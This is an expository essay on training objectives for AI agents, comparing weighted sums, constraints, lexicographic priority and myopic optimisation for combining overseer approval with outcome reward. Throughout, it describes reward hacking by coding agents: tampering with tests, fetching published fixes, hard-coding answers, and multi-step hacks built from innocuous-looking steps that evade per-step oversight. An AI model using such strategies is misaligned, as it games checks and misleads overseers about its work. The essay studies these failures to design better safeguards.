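# Constrained and Lexicographic Alternatives to Weighted Sums of Approval and Outcome Reward

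## Two training signals and four ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the system an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy: for every state the agent can find itself in, the policy gives a probability for each action open to it. A step is one such choice plus whatever the environment sends back. An episode is the whole run of steps from the start of a task to its end. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over chance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which amounts to

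J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. Because the sum runs over the whole episode, an early action can earn credit for a reward that arrives fifty steps later. Agents learn to plan this way. They can learn to prepare a cheat in exactly the same way.

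Suppose an agent is being trained to fix a bug in a software project. It reads the files, reproduces the bug, edits the code, runs the program and submits a patch. Training can use two scores. The first is approval, which an overseer (a person, a group or another model) gives each step as the agent takes it, judging the step itself and not its later results. The second is outcome reward, which depends on the result the agent achieves, such as how the finished patch does on a suite of tests or, for a trading agent, how much profit it makes. If an overseer waits to see whether the tests pass and then rates the steps to match, those ratings are outcome reward, not approval.

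Tests are easy to run in bulk. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents by the developers of the Qwen language models, says most people in the field consider a pass/fail test result the most reliable reward for this kind of task. But that result is a single number covering everything the agent did, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, points out that a single reward at the end gets sparser and noisier per step as the task gets longer. That makes step-by-step ratings attractive even when cheating is not a concern.

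*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models on either signal. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

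### Why neither signal is enough alone

Outcome reward depends only on the result, regardless of how the agent got it. This allows reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject. Coding agents have many ways to do this, such as looking up the published fix online, finding it in the project's history, or altering the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the developers of the language model of that name, lists cases in which agents downloaded an upstream file that already contained the repair. A patch obtained this way passes the tests but doesn't show whether the agent can fix bugs.

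The Qwen Team trained one model on test results alone and another with a monitor that read the log of each attempt and cut the reward for suspicious shortcuts. On three benchmarks of real software repairs, the model without the monitor passed the tests using a flagged shortcut in 28.57% of attempts and passed cleanly in 40.22%. With the monitor, those figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The overall pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to about 61%, while clean repairs rose by half. Someone comparing the models by outcome reward alone would have preferred the one with fewer clean repairs. However, "clean" here means "not flagged by the monitor", and the second model was trained against that same monitor, so any shortcut it missed would count as clean. The team had a reviewing agent look for new tricks and update the monitor during training, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

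Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on agents built from six frontier models, and 33% of the agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would count. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But even a low starting rate can rise if training continues on outcome reward. If one response in a group of eight passes the tests by cheating and the seven honest ones fail, GRPO gives the cheating response an advantage of roughly 2.5, and training pushes the policy towards it.

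Reward hacks differ in how many steps they need. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines single-step reward hacking as taking an undesired action that receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps were jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient. One of the paper's test environments allows both kinds. An agent first writes tests for a programming problem, and a model scores the tests for validity and correctness. The agent then writes code, which those tests score. In the multi-step hack, the agent writes tests that are correct but so easy that bad code passes them. The easy tests bring no extra reward when the agent writes them, but they raise the reward for bad code in the next step. In the single-step hack, the agent writes a program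 that recognises the expected test inputs and prints the expected answer for each, which needs no preparation in the earlier step.

An overseer who reads the hard-coded program has a fair chance of seeing what is wrong with it. The easy tests are much harder to object to, because each one is valid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the steps in such strategies as "individually innocuous" and harmful only in combination. An overseer who rates every step may therefore still miss a hack that the agent has spread across several of them.

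Approval is also limited by what the overseer can foresee. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and recognized it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who rated moves by how good they looked would have rated it poorly, and an agent trained on those ratings would have learned not to play it. Go defines winning exactly, so the outcome was a safe guide. When the outcome measure is flawed, a baffling action that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot in general be relied on to tell which.

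Approval can be hacked too. Chatbots that learn to tell people what they already believe are exploiting human ratings, and they can do so in a single reply. Both approval and outcome reward can be wrong, but in different cases, which is the reason for wanting both.

How the two signals are combined matters mainly when they disagree. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of language-model agents, states that behaviour that maximises the cumulative reward for steps also maximises the final outcome only if the two rank actions compatibly. If the step rewards reverse the order of the best actions, following them worsens the outcome, and even a tie can let the agent pick the worse action. Some reversals should be expected when both the overseer and the tests are fallible, and the combination rule determines how training handles them.

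### Where approval-based training came from

Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent would choose the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly after thinking it over, whereas a conventional agent chooses whatever it expects to achieve its goal. Part of the appeal was that mistakes should be milder. A careless overseer would get a lacklustre assistant, while a badly specified goal might produce a capable system working against its owners. The drawback, already visible in the proposal, is that an action has to look good to both the overseer and the agent, so whichever has worse judgment limits how well the agent can perform.

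Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post in circulation by April 2022, turned this into a research programme. Ought, which was then building a research assistant called Elicit, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those that developers optimise end to end on final results to those made of steps that people understand, with each step supervised. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Ought wanted people to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason.

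The post gave two reasons. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or choosing a policy, produce outcomes too late to train on. Second, where outcomes are available, a sufficiently capable system will find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Ought acknowledged that little of this was new and credited Christiano and the researcher Jonathan Uesato. It also acknowledged that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric and had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

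Ought expected most systems to fall between the two ends of its spectrum. One of its intermediate examples is an adviser for business decisions that imitates actions people judged good in advance, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among several that look similarly good. This is almost the same as giving approval strict priority, except that Ought's adviser would use predicted results instead of observed ones.

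### The four rules

Developers today mostly combine several rewards by trial and error. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an engineering choice in which teams use weighted sums, constraints or rescaling and retune them for each project, assuming that some setting will work. Below, A(π) denotes the expected approval for policy π in an episode, and O(π) denotes its expected outcome reward.

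The weighted sum turns both into one number:

maximise O(π) + w·A(π)

The weight w is the exchange rate between approval and outcome reward. With w = 10, the agent should give up one unit of approval for anything more than ten units of outcome reward. No amount of disapproval rules out an action if its outcome reward is large enough to outweigh it.

A constraint sets a floor under approval and leaves the rest to outcome:

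maximise O(π) subject to A(π) ≥ c

A policy whose approval is below the threshold c is unacceptable however good its outcomes are, and approval above c brings no further benefit. Training usually enforces this threshold with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on approval that rises while approval is below c and falls while it is above. A gated reward is similar, but it counts one signal only when the other has been satisfied, for instance by crediting passed tests only in episodes the overseer accepts.

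Strict priority, or lexicographic order, does without a floor:

maximise A(π); among the policies that tie for the maximum, maximise O(π)

Lexicographic priority is named after the way dictionaries sort words, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first is the same. Skalse and colleagues say it is qualitatively different from a constraint and will in general lead to different policies. A constraint requires someone to set an acceptable level of approval, and if that level is modest, the agent has no reason to exceed it. Lexicographic priority needs no such level because it requires the highest approval the environment allows. Exact ties are rare, so practical versions add slack, a margin within which policies count as tied.

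The remaining proposal changes what the agent gets credit for. In each state s, the agent should choose the action a that does the following:

maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is only the reward that arrives with that action, which is the same as setting γ to zero in the formula for expected return. This is the method of Farquhar and colleagues, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The agent can still learn to do things that take many steps, but the foresight has to come from the overseer, whose approval expresses how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. In the bug-fixing case, the test results would train the action that submits the patch but not the steps that prepared it. MONA still adds approval and reward together, so their relative scale still matters.

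### An example with four options

Suppose the bug-fixing agent can do its task in four ways. Approval is the overseer's average rating, from 0 to 1, over the steps of an episode, and outcome is the number of tests passed out of ten. The numbers are invented.

| Option | What the agent does | Approval A | Outcome O |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Follows the overseer's preferred method to the letter | 1.00 | 2 |
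| Q | Departs from it slightly where that helps | 0.95 | 5 |
| R | Takes an honest but unfamiliar route that the overseer finds hard to follow | 0.80 | 6 |
| S | Tampers with the tests (a hack) | 0.40 | 10 |

From P to S, approval falls and outcome reward rises, so no option beats another on both. The designer wants to avoid S, but which of the others is best depends on how much one trusts the overseer, who gave R a mediocre mark. Someone who thinks the overseer is usually right will lean towards P or Q, while someone who has Move 37 in mind may want R.

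The table has enough information to apply a weight, a threshold or an order of priority, but not to apply one-step optimisation. One-step optimisation depends on when each reward arrives within the episode, so two options with identical totals can fare differently.

The example also optimistically assumes that the overseer notices something wrong with S and marks it down to 0.40. A fifth option could game the tests through a series of steps that each look harmless, as with the easy tests above, and have an approval of 1.00 and an outcome of 10. It would then match P on approval and beat everything else in the table, and the weighted sum (for any positive w), the constraint and strict priority would all select it.

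## The case for a weighted sum, and what no weight can select

Adding the two signals together is the obvious first approach. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, but they acknowledge the advantages of a weighted sum. It is a single objective that existing training code can optimise directly, and each training step takes about as much compute as it would with one signal. With GRPO, the developer only has to add w times approval to each response's reward before computing the group average.

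Ramirez and his co-authors also concede that a fixed weight may be better for a soft preference, or for a proxy with no clear threshold. Approval often fits that description. If an overseer gives an unfamiliar repair a mark of 0.80, the mark may reflect the overseer's confusion more than any fault in the repair. A weighted sum lets a good enough outcome make up for the low mark, which a threshold of 0.90 would not allow.

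### Weighted sums in use

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, use a sum of this kind to train computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. A judge model scores the whole attempt and also each step in it, and the reward is

(score for the whole attempt) + 2 × (mean score of its steps)

GRPO then gives every step in the attempt the same advantage. Wan and colleagues trained one model to use presentation software. It succeeded on 33.62% of test tasks when trained on the whole-attempt score alone, and on 38.84% with the step term added. The standard deviation between repeated runs was about 2 points, so a 5-point gain in one comparison is encouraging but not conclusive.

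The weight of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scales of the two scores. Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, adding a constant to the whole-attempt score has no effect, and doubling that score is the same as halving the weight. The step scores are also not strictly approval, because the judge sees a timeline of the whole attempt before classifying any step and can mark a step down for its later consequences.

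Some reward hacking may also have persisted despite the mixing. In runs with a second model, the share of training attempts that the judge passed rose by 13.7 points, while the share that passed the benchmark's own rules rose by only 9.5. The rules are sometimes wrong too, so the difference is not all hacking, but the agent may have learned some behaviour that only the judge accepts.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of a small language model learning mathematics, uses the same form. Its reward is λ times the share of correct intermediate steps plus (1 − λ) times the score for the final answer, with λ set to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Dividing by 1 − λ gives w values of 9, 1 and 1/9, respectively.

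Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, propose a fixed-coefficient sum as future work. In the system they trained, a coach model gives each action one score, and for the last action it also sees how the result compares with the true answer, when that is available. This avoids having to choose a weight, but the coach still makes the trade-off, and nobody can read off the relative weights it used.

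### The argument from rational choice

The theoretical case for a single number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on choice under uncertainty in the 1940s. Their theory concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible results. A policy is a lottery over episodes, because chance affects what happens when the agent follows it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries X, Y and Z:

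- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin that gives X on heads and Z on tails to a coin that gives Y on heads and Z on tails, however the coins are weighted, provided both have the same weighting.
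- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the person's ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which gives each result a number. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) credits Continuity, the condition that strict priority violates, with making one number enough.

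The corresponding idea in reinforcement learning is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis requires. If the four conditions hold, the change in utility at each step can always serve as the reward, but this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues treat these as conditions that a goal may or may not meet, so they neither endorse nor reject the hypothesis outright.

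None of this yet favours a weighted sum of approval and outcome reward. A designer could assign ten units of utility to episodes in which the tests pass and the overseer approves, and zero to all others. This is a gated reward, and it satisfies all four conditions. The theorem requires a single number but does not specify how to compute it from the two signals.

Suppose the designer also cares only about a policy's average approval and average outcome reward. If a fair coin decides which of two policies to follow, each average is halfway between the two policies' averages, and expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities. A utility that depends only on the two averages and has this property must be a constant plus a fixed multiple of each average. If the designer wants more of both, this utility ranks policies by O + wA for some positive w. This seems to me the best argument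 for the weighted sum, and a critic has to reject one of the four conditions or the claim that only averages matter.

A threshold on average approval conflicts with Independence. Suppose the designer choosing among the four ways of fixing the bug requires average approval of at least 0.90. Option Q (approval 0.95, five tests passed) meets the requirement and option R (0.80, six tests) does not, so the designer prefers Q. Now suppose a fair coin decides between one of these and option P (1.00, two tests). Mixing Q with P gives average approval of 0.975 and an average of 3.5 tests passed, while mixing R with P gives 0.90 and 4. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the designer now prefers the one containing R because it passes more tests, which reverses the original preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems can violate Independence, and another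 to show that they can violate Continuity.

The reversal, which a defender of the weighted sum will say makes the threshold incoherent, happens only because P's surplus approval offsets R's shortfall. A designer who wanted every episode to reach 0.90 would never have allowed that. The example is therefore stronger evidence against thresholds on averages than against minimum standards in general.

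### Weights that match a threshold or a priority

In well-behaved problems, choosing a weight or a threshold makes little difference to the result. Suppose the highest outcome reward available at approval level A is 10 − 10A², so that each increase in approval reduces outcome reward by more than the last. The weighted sum is then 10 − 10A² + wA, which is largest at A = w/20. A designer who wants approval of 0.80 can set w to 16, and every other level between 0 and 1 also has a weight that selects it.

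The number 16 is both the rate at which outcome reward falls as approval rises past 0.80 and the Lagrange multiplier for a threshold of 0.80. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that in a convex problem, where the trade-off curve never bends inward, the solution to the constrained problem also optimises a weighted sum whose weights are the Lagrange multipliers. The designer still has to find those multipliers, and deep learning problems are rarely convex.

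A weight can also reproduce strict priority if there are finitely many options. Let A* be the highest approval on offer and δ the smallest gap between two different approval levels. An option with less than the highest approval has a total of at most

O_max + w(A* − δ)

while an option with the highest approval has a total of at least

O_min + wA*

The second total is larger whenever

w > (O_max − O_min) / δ

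Above this weight, no outcome reward can make up for lower approval. Options that tie on approval have the same wA term, so their ranking depends only on outcome reward, as it does under strict priority.

In the bug-fixing example, outcomes range from 2 to 10 and the smallest gap in approval is 0.05, which gives a bound of 8/0.05 = 160. This bound is sufficient but not necessary, since P already wins at any weight above 60. The lower weight is enough because Q, P's closest rival in approval, passes five tests rather than ten.

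The bound grows as approval becomes finer-grained. An overseer who rates 50 steps in tenths of a point can produce averages only 0.002 apart. With outcomes from 0 to 10, the bound is then 5,000. At that weight, a difference of ten passed tests counts for no more than a tenth of a point on one step's rating, so ordinary noise in the ratings would outweigh the tests. If approval can take any value in a range, δ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Shakerinava and colleagues note that no single number can preserve a lexicographic order over a full square of values.

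### The option that never wins

The table gives the weighted sum for each of the four options at several weights, with the winning total in bold.

| Option | Total | w = 5 | w = 9 | w = 10 | w = 30 | w = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (preferred method) | 2 + w | 7 | 11 | 12 | 32 | **72** |
| Q (slight departure) | 5 + 0.95w | 9.75 | 13.55 | **14.5** | **33.5** | 71.5 |
| R (honest, unfamiliar) | 6 + 0.80w | 10 | 13.2 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
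| S (tampers with tests) | 10 + 0.40w | **12** | **13.6** | 14 | 22 | 38 |

S and Q tie when 10 + 0.40w = 5 + 0.95w, which gives w = 5/0.55, or about 9.09. Q and P tie when 5 + 0.95w = 2 + w, which gives w = 60. S therefore scores highest when w is below 9.09, Q when it is between 9.09 and 60, and P when it is above 60. A small increase in w past 9.09 moves the agent from tampering with the tests to a repair the overseer rates at 0.95, while raising w from 10 to 59 doesn't change the agent's choice.

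No weight selects R, because R scores higher than S only when w is above 10 and higher than Q only when w is below 6.67. A designer who distrusts the overseer's mark and wants R cannot get it by adjusting w.

The reason can be seen on a plot with approval on the horizontal axis and outcome reward on the vertical axis. Options with equal totals lie on a straight line that falls by w units of outcome for each unit of approval. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an option. It can stop only on the convex envelope, the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. Between S and Q, the envelope has an outcome of 6.36 at approval 0.80. R has the same approval but an outcome of 6, so it lies just inside the envelope and no weight can select it.

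Whether any weight can select R therefore depends on the other options. If tampering passed eight tests instead of ten, R would win for weights between 5 and 6.67. Increasing the outcome reward of a hack can mean that no weight selects an honest option, even though the honest option itself has not changed.

### When every weight gives an extreme

With a continuous range of options, the dent can take up the whole curve between its two ends. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. The aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. If we treat cos x as task error and sin x as harm, error falls from 1 to 0 as x rises, while harm rises from 0 to 1.

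If the limit on harm is 0.5, the best choice is the largest x that respects it, because error falls as x rises. That is x = π/6, where harm is exactly 0.5 and error is about 0.87.

A weighted sum replaces the limit with a fixed coefficient c and minimises cos x + c sin x. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it arches upwards in between, so the minimum is always at an end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, with no error and the greatest possible harm. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, with no harm and the greatest possible error. If c = 1, the two ends tie at 1, while the sum is about 1.41 in the middle. No coefficient gives π/6 or any other point between the ends.

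Using the Lagrange multiplier as the coefficient does not work here. For this limit the multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58, which gives x = π/2 and breaks the limit completely. The same method worked for the curve 10 − 10A² because that curve bulges outwards. A developer cannot easily check in advance which kind of curve a problem has because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, the check depends on knowing the trade-off around the limit, which requires solving the constrained problem first.

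### Randomising between policies

Defenders of the weighted sum can fairly reply that an agent can randomise. If it uses x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half, its average error and average harm are both 0.5. This meets the limit on average, with much less error than the 0.87 at π/6. Randomising makes the set of achievable averages convex, and every best trade-off lies on its edge.

The same applies to the bug-fixing agent. If it follows Q in eight of every eleven episodes and S in the other three, its average approval is 0.80, the same as R's, but it passes an average of 6.36 tests, compared with 6 for R. If only averages matter, the weighted sum correctly excludes R.

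Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why a fixed weight is still not enough. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a sequential decision problem, and a constrained MDP adds limits on further expected returns. Suppose the designer wants the best mixture with average approval of at least 0.90, which is Q in ten episodes out of eleven and S in one, for an average of 5.45 tests. This mixture maximises the sum only at a weight of 9.09, where Q, S and every mixture of them total 13.64. The agent would therefore get the same total from the wanted mixture as from tampering with the tests every time. At a slightly lower weight it should always choose S, and at a slightly higher one always Q.

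Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. An ordinary MDP with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. If the right weight were enough to solve a constrained problem, some deterministic policy would always solve it too. He gives a small example of a constrained problem that no deterministic policy solves.

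The example has two states, left and right. Being in the right state earns 1 on both rewards, and staying in the left state earns 0 on both. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained reward, whose average must not fall below zero. Only the immediate reward counts. If the agent starts on the left three times out of four, the best permitted policy moves right with probability one third, for an average main reward of 0.5. A deterministic policy must stay on the left to meet the constraint, and averages 0.25. At the critical weight of 1, moving earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so the combined reward does not favor moving a third of the time over moving always or never.

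Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins equally often on average, so the opponent's current strategy gives you no reason to randomise. You randomise because the opponent could change strategy and exploit anything more predictable. In a constrained problem, the weight takes the opponent's role, and the solution is the policy that would still do well if the weight could change.

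The designer may not want the mixture either. The mixture that outscores R tampers with the tests in three out of eleven episodes, and it would also beat R under a constraint requiring average approval of 0.80. Randomising helps when only the averages matter, but not when the designer wants an honest repair every time. Szepesvári adds that it is hard to get people to accept randomised decisions in many applications, because they raise problems of accountability and explanation.

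*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives a compatible result for a broader class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. In general, no stationary reward can express these problems, where a stationary reward is one that depends only on the state and action and does not change over time. Both results concern fixed rewards, and Szepesvári argues that ordinary gradient-based training can still solve a constrained problem if the weight keeps adjusting while the policy learns.

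## Approval as a constraint: Lagrangian training

The standard model for a threshold on approval is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the aim as

maximise v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every i from 1 to N

where v₀ is the expected return on the main reward, vᵢ is the expected return on the i-th further reward, and θᵢ is its threshold. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on scores that imitate people's ratings.) With approval as the only further reward, this becomes the familiar rule: maximise O(π) subject to A(π) ≥ c. Much of the safety literature puts an upper limit on a cost instead, but a maximum on disapproval is the same thing as a minimum on approval.

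A return is a sum over steps, so an agent could reach a threshold on total approval by adding easy steps that the overseer rates well. Using the average rating per step, as the bug-fixing example does, removes that incentive but creates an incentive to dilute a bad step with harmless ones.

### What the threshold applies to

A CMDP constrains average approval over episodes, so an episode with high approval can make up for one with low approval. A designer can set a stricter constraint by requiring every episode, or every step, to reach the threshold. The designer can loosen this by requiring only some share of episodes, such as 90%, to reach it.

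The table applies three of these requirements to the bug-fixing agent, which can randomise between its four options. P has an approval of 1.00 and passes two tests, Q has 0.95 and passes five, R has 0.80 and passes six, and S, which tampers with the tests, has 0.40 and passes ten.

| Requirement | Best policy | Average tests passed | Episodes with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval of at least 0.80 | Q in 8 of 11 episodes, S in 3 | 6.36 | 27% |
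| Approval of at least 0.80 in 90% of episodes | R in 90%, S in 10% | 6.40 | 10% |
| Approval of at least 0.80 in every episode | R always | 6.00 | 0% |

The designer would have to raise the threshold of an average constraint to 0.95 to exclude S altogether, and at that threshold Q alone is best. Only the constraint on every episode selects R, the honest repair, which no weighted sum selects.

A constraint on every step is stricter still. With an average of 0.80, R passes if all ten steps are rated 0.80, but fails if eight are rated 1.00 and two are rated zero. A per-step rule stops an agent from hiding one bad step among many good ones, but it also means that one mistaken rating can disqualify a whole repair. None of these rules excludes a hack whose steps all earn full approval, like the valid but easy tests in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

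"With high probability" can also describe the designer's confidence rather than the agent's behaviour. Because the designer measures only a sample of episodes, a high-confidence constraint requires, for example, 95% certainty that the agent's true average approval is at least 0.80. This guards against a sample that happens to overstate approval, but an agent can meet the constraint and still tamper in some episodes.

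### A weight that moves

The usual way to enforce an average constraint is to combine the objective and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = O(π) + λ(A(π) − c), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy misses the threshold, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves O(π). A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore has the highest outcome reward among policies that meet the threshold, so it solves the constrained problem.

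Training alternates between the two sides. With λ held fixed, the term −λc is the same for every policy, so the policy update simply maximises O + λA, a weighted sum with w = λ. Then λ moves. The slope of L with respect to λ is A(π) − c, and the opponent wants L to fall, so the update goes against the slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − Â))

Here Â is the approval measured in the latest batch of episodes and η is a step size. The maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from going negative, so training never rewards disapproval.

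Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is the special case η = 0, in which the multiplier stays at its starting value. Constrained training adds little computation. In their two timing tests, both on small models, runs took 5.2% and 1.6% longer than with a fixed weight.

In theory, alternating like this gives the right answer if the agent may randomise and at least one policy strictly exceeds the threshold (Slater's condition). If the overseer gives no policy an average above 0.75, none can reach 0.80 and λ grows without limit. Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a useful warning, since a multiplier that keeps growing often means that the constraint can't be satisfied.

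### The multiplier in the four-option example

In this example, the threshold is 0.80, the step size is 5 and the multiplier λ starts at zero. At each update, the agent adopts the option with the highest total O + λA, and λ then changes according to that option's approval. The table omits P because its total is never close to the highest in this range.

| Update | λ | Total for Q | Total for R | Total for S | Choice | Change in λ |
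|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | **10** | S | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.9 | 7.6 | **10.8** | S | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.8 | 9.2 | **11.6** | S | +2 |
| 4 | 6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | **12.4** | S | +2 |
| 5 | 8 | 12.6 | 12.4 | **13.2** | S | +2 |
| 6 | 10 | **14.5** | 14 | 14 | Q | −0.75 |
| 7 | 9.25 | **13.79** | 13.4 | 13.7 | Q | −0.75 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 13.08 | 12.8 | **13.4** | S | +2 |
| 9 | 10.5 | **14.98** | 14.4 | 14.2 | Q | −0.75 |

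S's approval is 0.40 below the threshold, so each update on S adds 5 × 0.40 = 2 to the multiplier λ. Q's approval is 0.15 above it, so each update on Q subtracts 0.75. From update 8 onwards, the process repeats every eleven updates, with S chosen three times and Q eight times. Averaged over the cycle, approval is 0.80 and the agent passes 6.36 tests, the same as in the best mixture. The averages have to match because λ can return to its starting value only if the shortfalls and surpluses cancel.

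The agent never chooses R because the multiplier enters the total as a weight, and at every weight another option has a higher total than R. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 9.09, where S and Q tie, but the agent would still switch between them.

Real language models change more gradually than this, and training usually penalizes moving away from the starting model by β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. With this penalty, each fixed λ has a single best policy, found by multiplying the starting probability of each option by exp((O + λA)/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

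Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts with equal probabilities and β = 1. At λ = 10.68, its average approval is 0.80, and it chooses Q 49% of the time, R 27%, S 20% and P 4%. A single multiplier now gives the required average, and the agent sometimes chooses R, but it still tampers with the tests in one episode out of five.

### Counting failures instead of averaging approval

The agent can learn to choose R if the multiplier responds to a different quantity. The constraint can instead require F(π), the share of episodes in which approval is below 0.80, to be zero. The agent then maximises O − λF, which is 2 for P, 5 for Q, 6 for R and 10 − λ for S. With λ = 0, the agent chooses S. Approval is below 0.80 in every episode, so F = 1 and a step size of 5 raises λ to 5. This lowers the value of S to 5, so the agent switches to R. Approval no longer falls below 0.80, so λ stays at 5 and the agent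 keeps choosing R.

Approval above the threshold brings no further benefit here, so Q loses its advantage over R. The weight on approval itself made R unreachable, and a multiplier on failures avoids this problem.

Counting failures treats an episode rated 0.79 the same as one rated 0.10, so the agent gets no credit for coming closer. Penalising the size of the shortfall fixes this. S is 0.40 short, so any penalty above 10 per unit of shortfall brings its total below R's 6, and the penalty can stay fixed. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their case against fixed weights because the penalties apply to violations and not to the constrained quantity as a whole. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise uses a fixed penalty to enforce a safety constraint on a language model.

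Noise is harder to deal with. R sits exactly on the threshold, so if the overseer's ratings scatter evenly around 0.80, about half of R's episodes will fail. A designer who wants R would have to set the threshold lower, perhaps at 0.75, before knowing that R exists.

### Oscillation and the last checkpoint

The multiplier is a running total of past shortfalls. It rises as long as approval is below the threshold, even when approval is improving quickly, so it peaks just as approval reaches the threshold. By then it is too high, and approval overshoots. Only a run of surpluses brings the multiplier back down, and that leaves it too low.

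Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that this can get worse over time. In the simplest form of their example, one player chooses x to maximise the product xy while another chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, x becomes x + αy and y becomes y − αx. The players circle the solution, and their squared distance from it grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step. With α = 0.1, it grows 1% per step and doubles about every 70 steps.

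The classical guarantees avoid this problem by averaging policies. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that, when the optimization problem is suitably convex, the average of all the policies visited during training converges to the solution even if the policies themselves do not. In the four-option example, choosing one of the eleven policies in the cycle at random before each episode would give average approval of exactly 0.80.

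Developers release a single checkpoint, though, rather than a random mixture of eleven. If training stops at update 8, 11 or 15, the released agent tampers with the tests every time and has an approval of 0.40. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters is no substitute for the mixture, because the resulting network need not behave like the average of the checkpoints. A careful developer would measure each checkpoint and keep one that meets the threshold, which here is always Q. Q avoids the tampering but passes five tests, when an honest repair could pass six.

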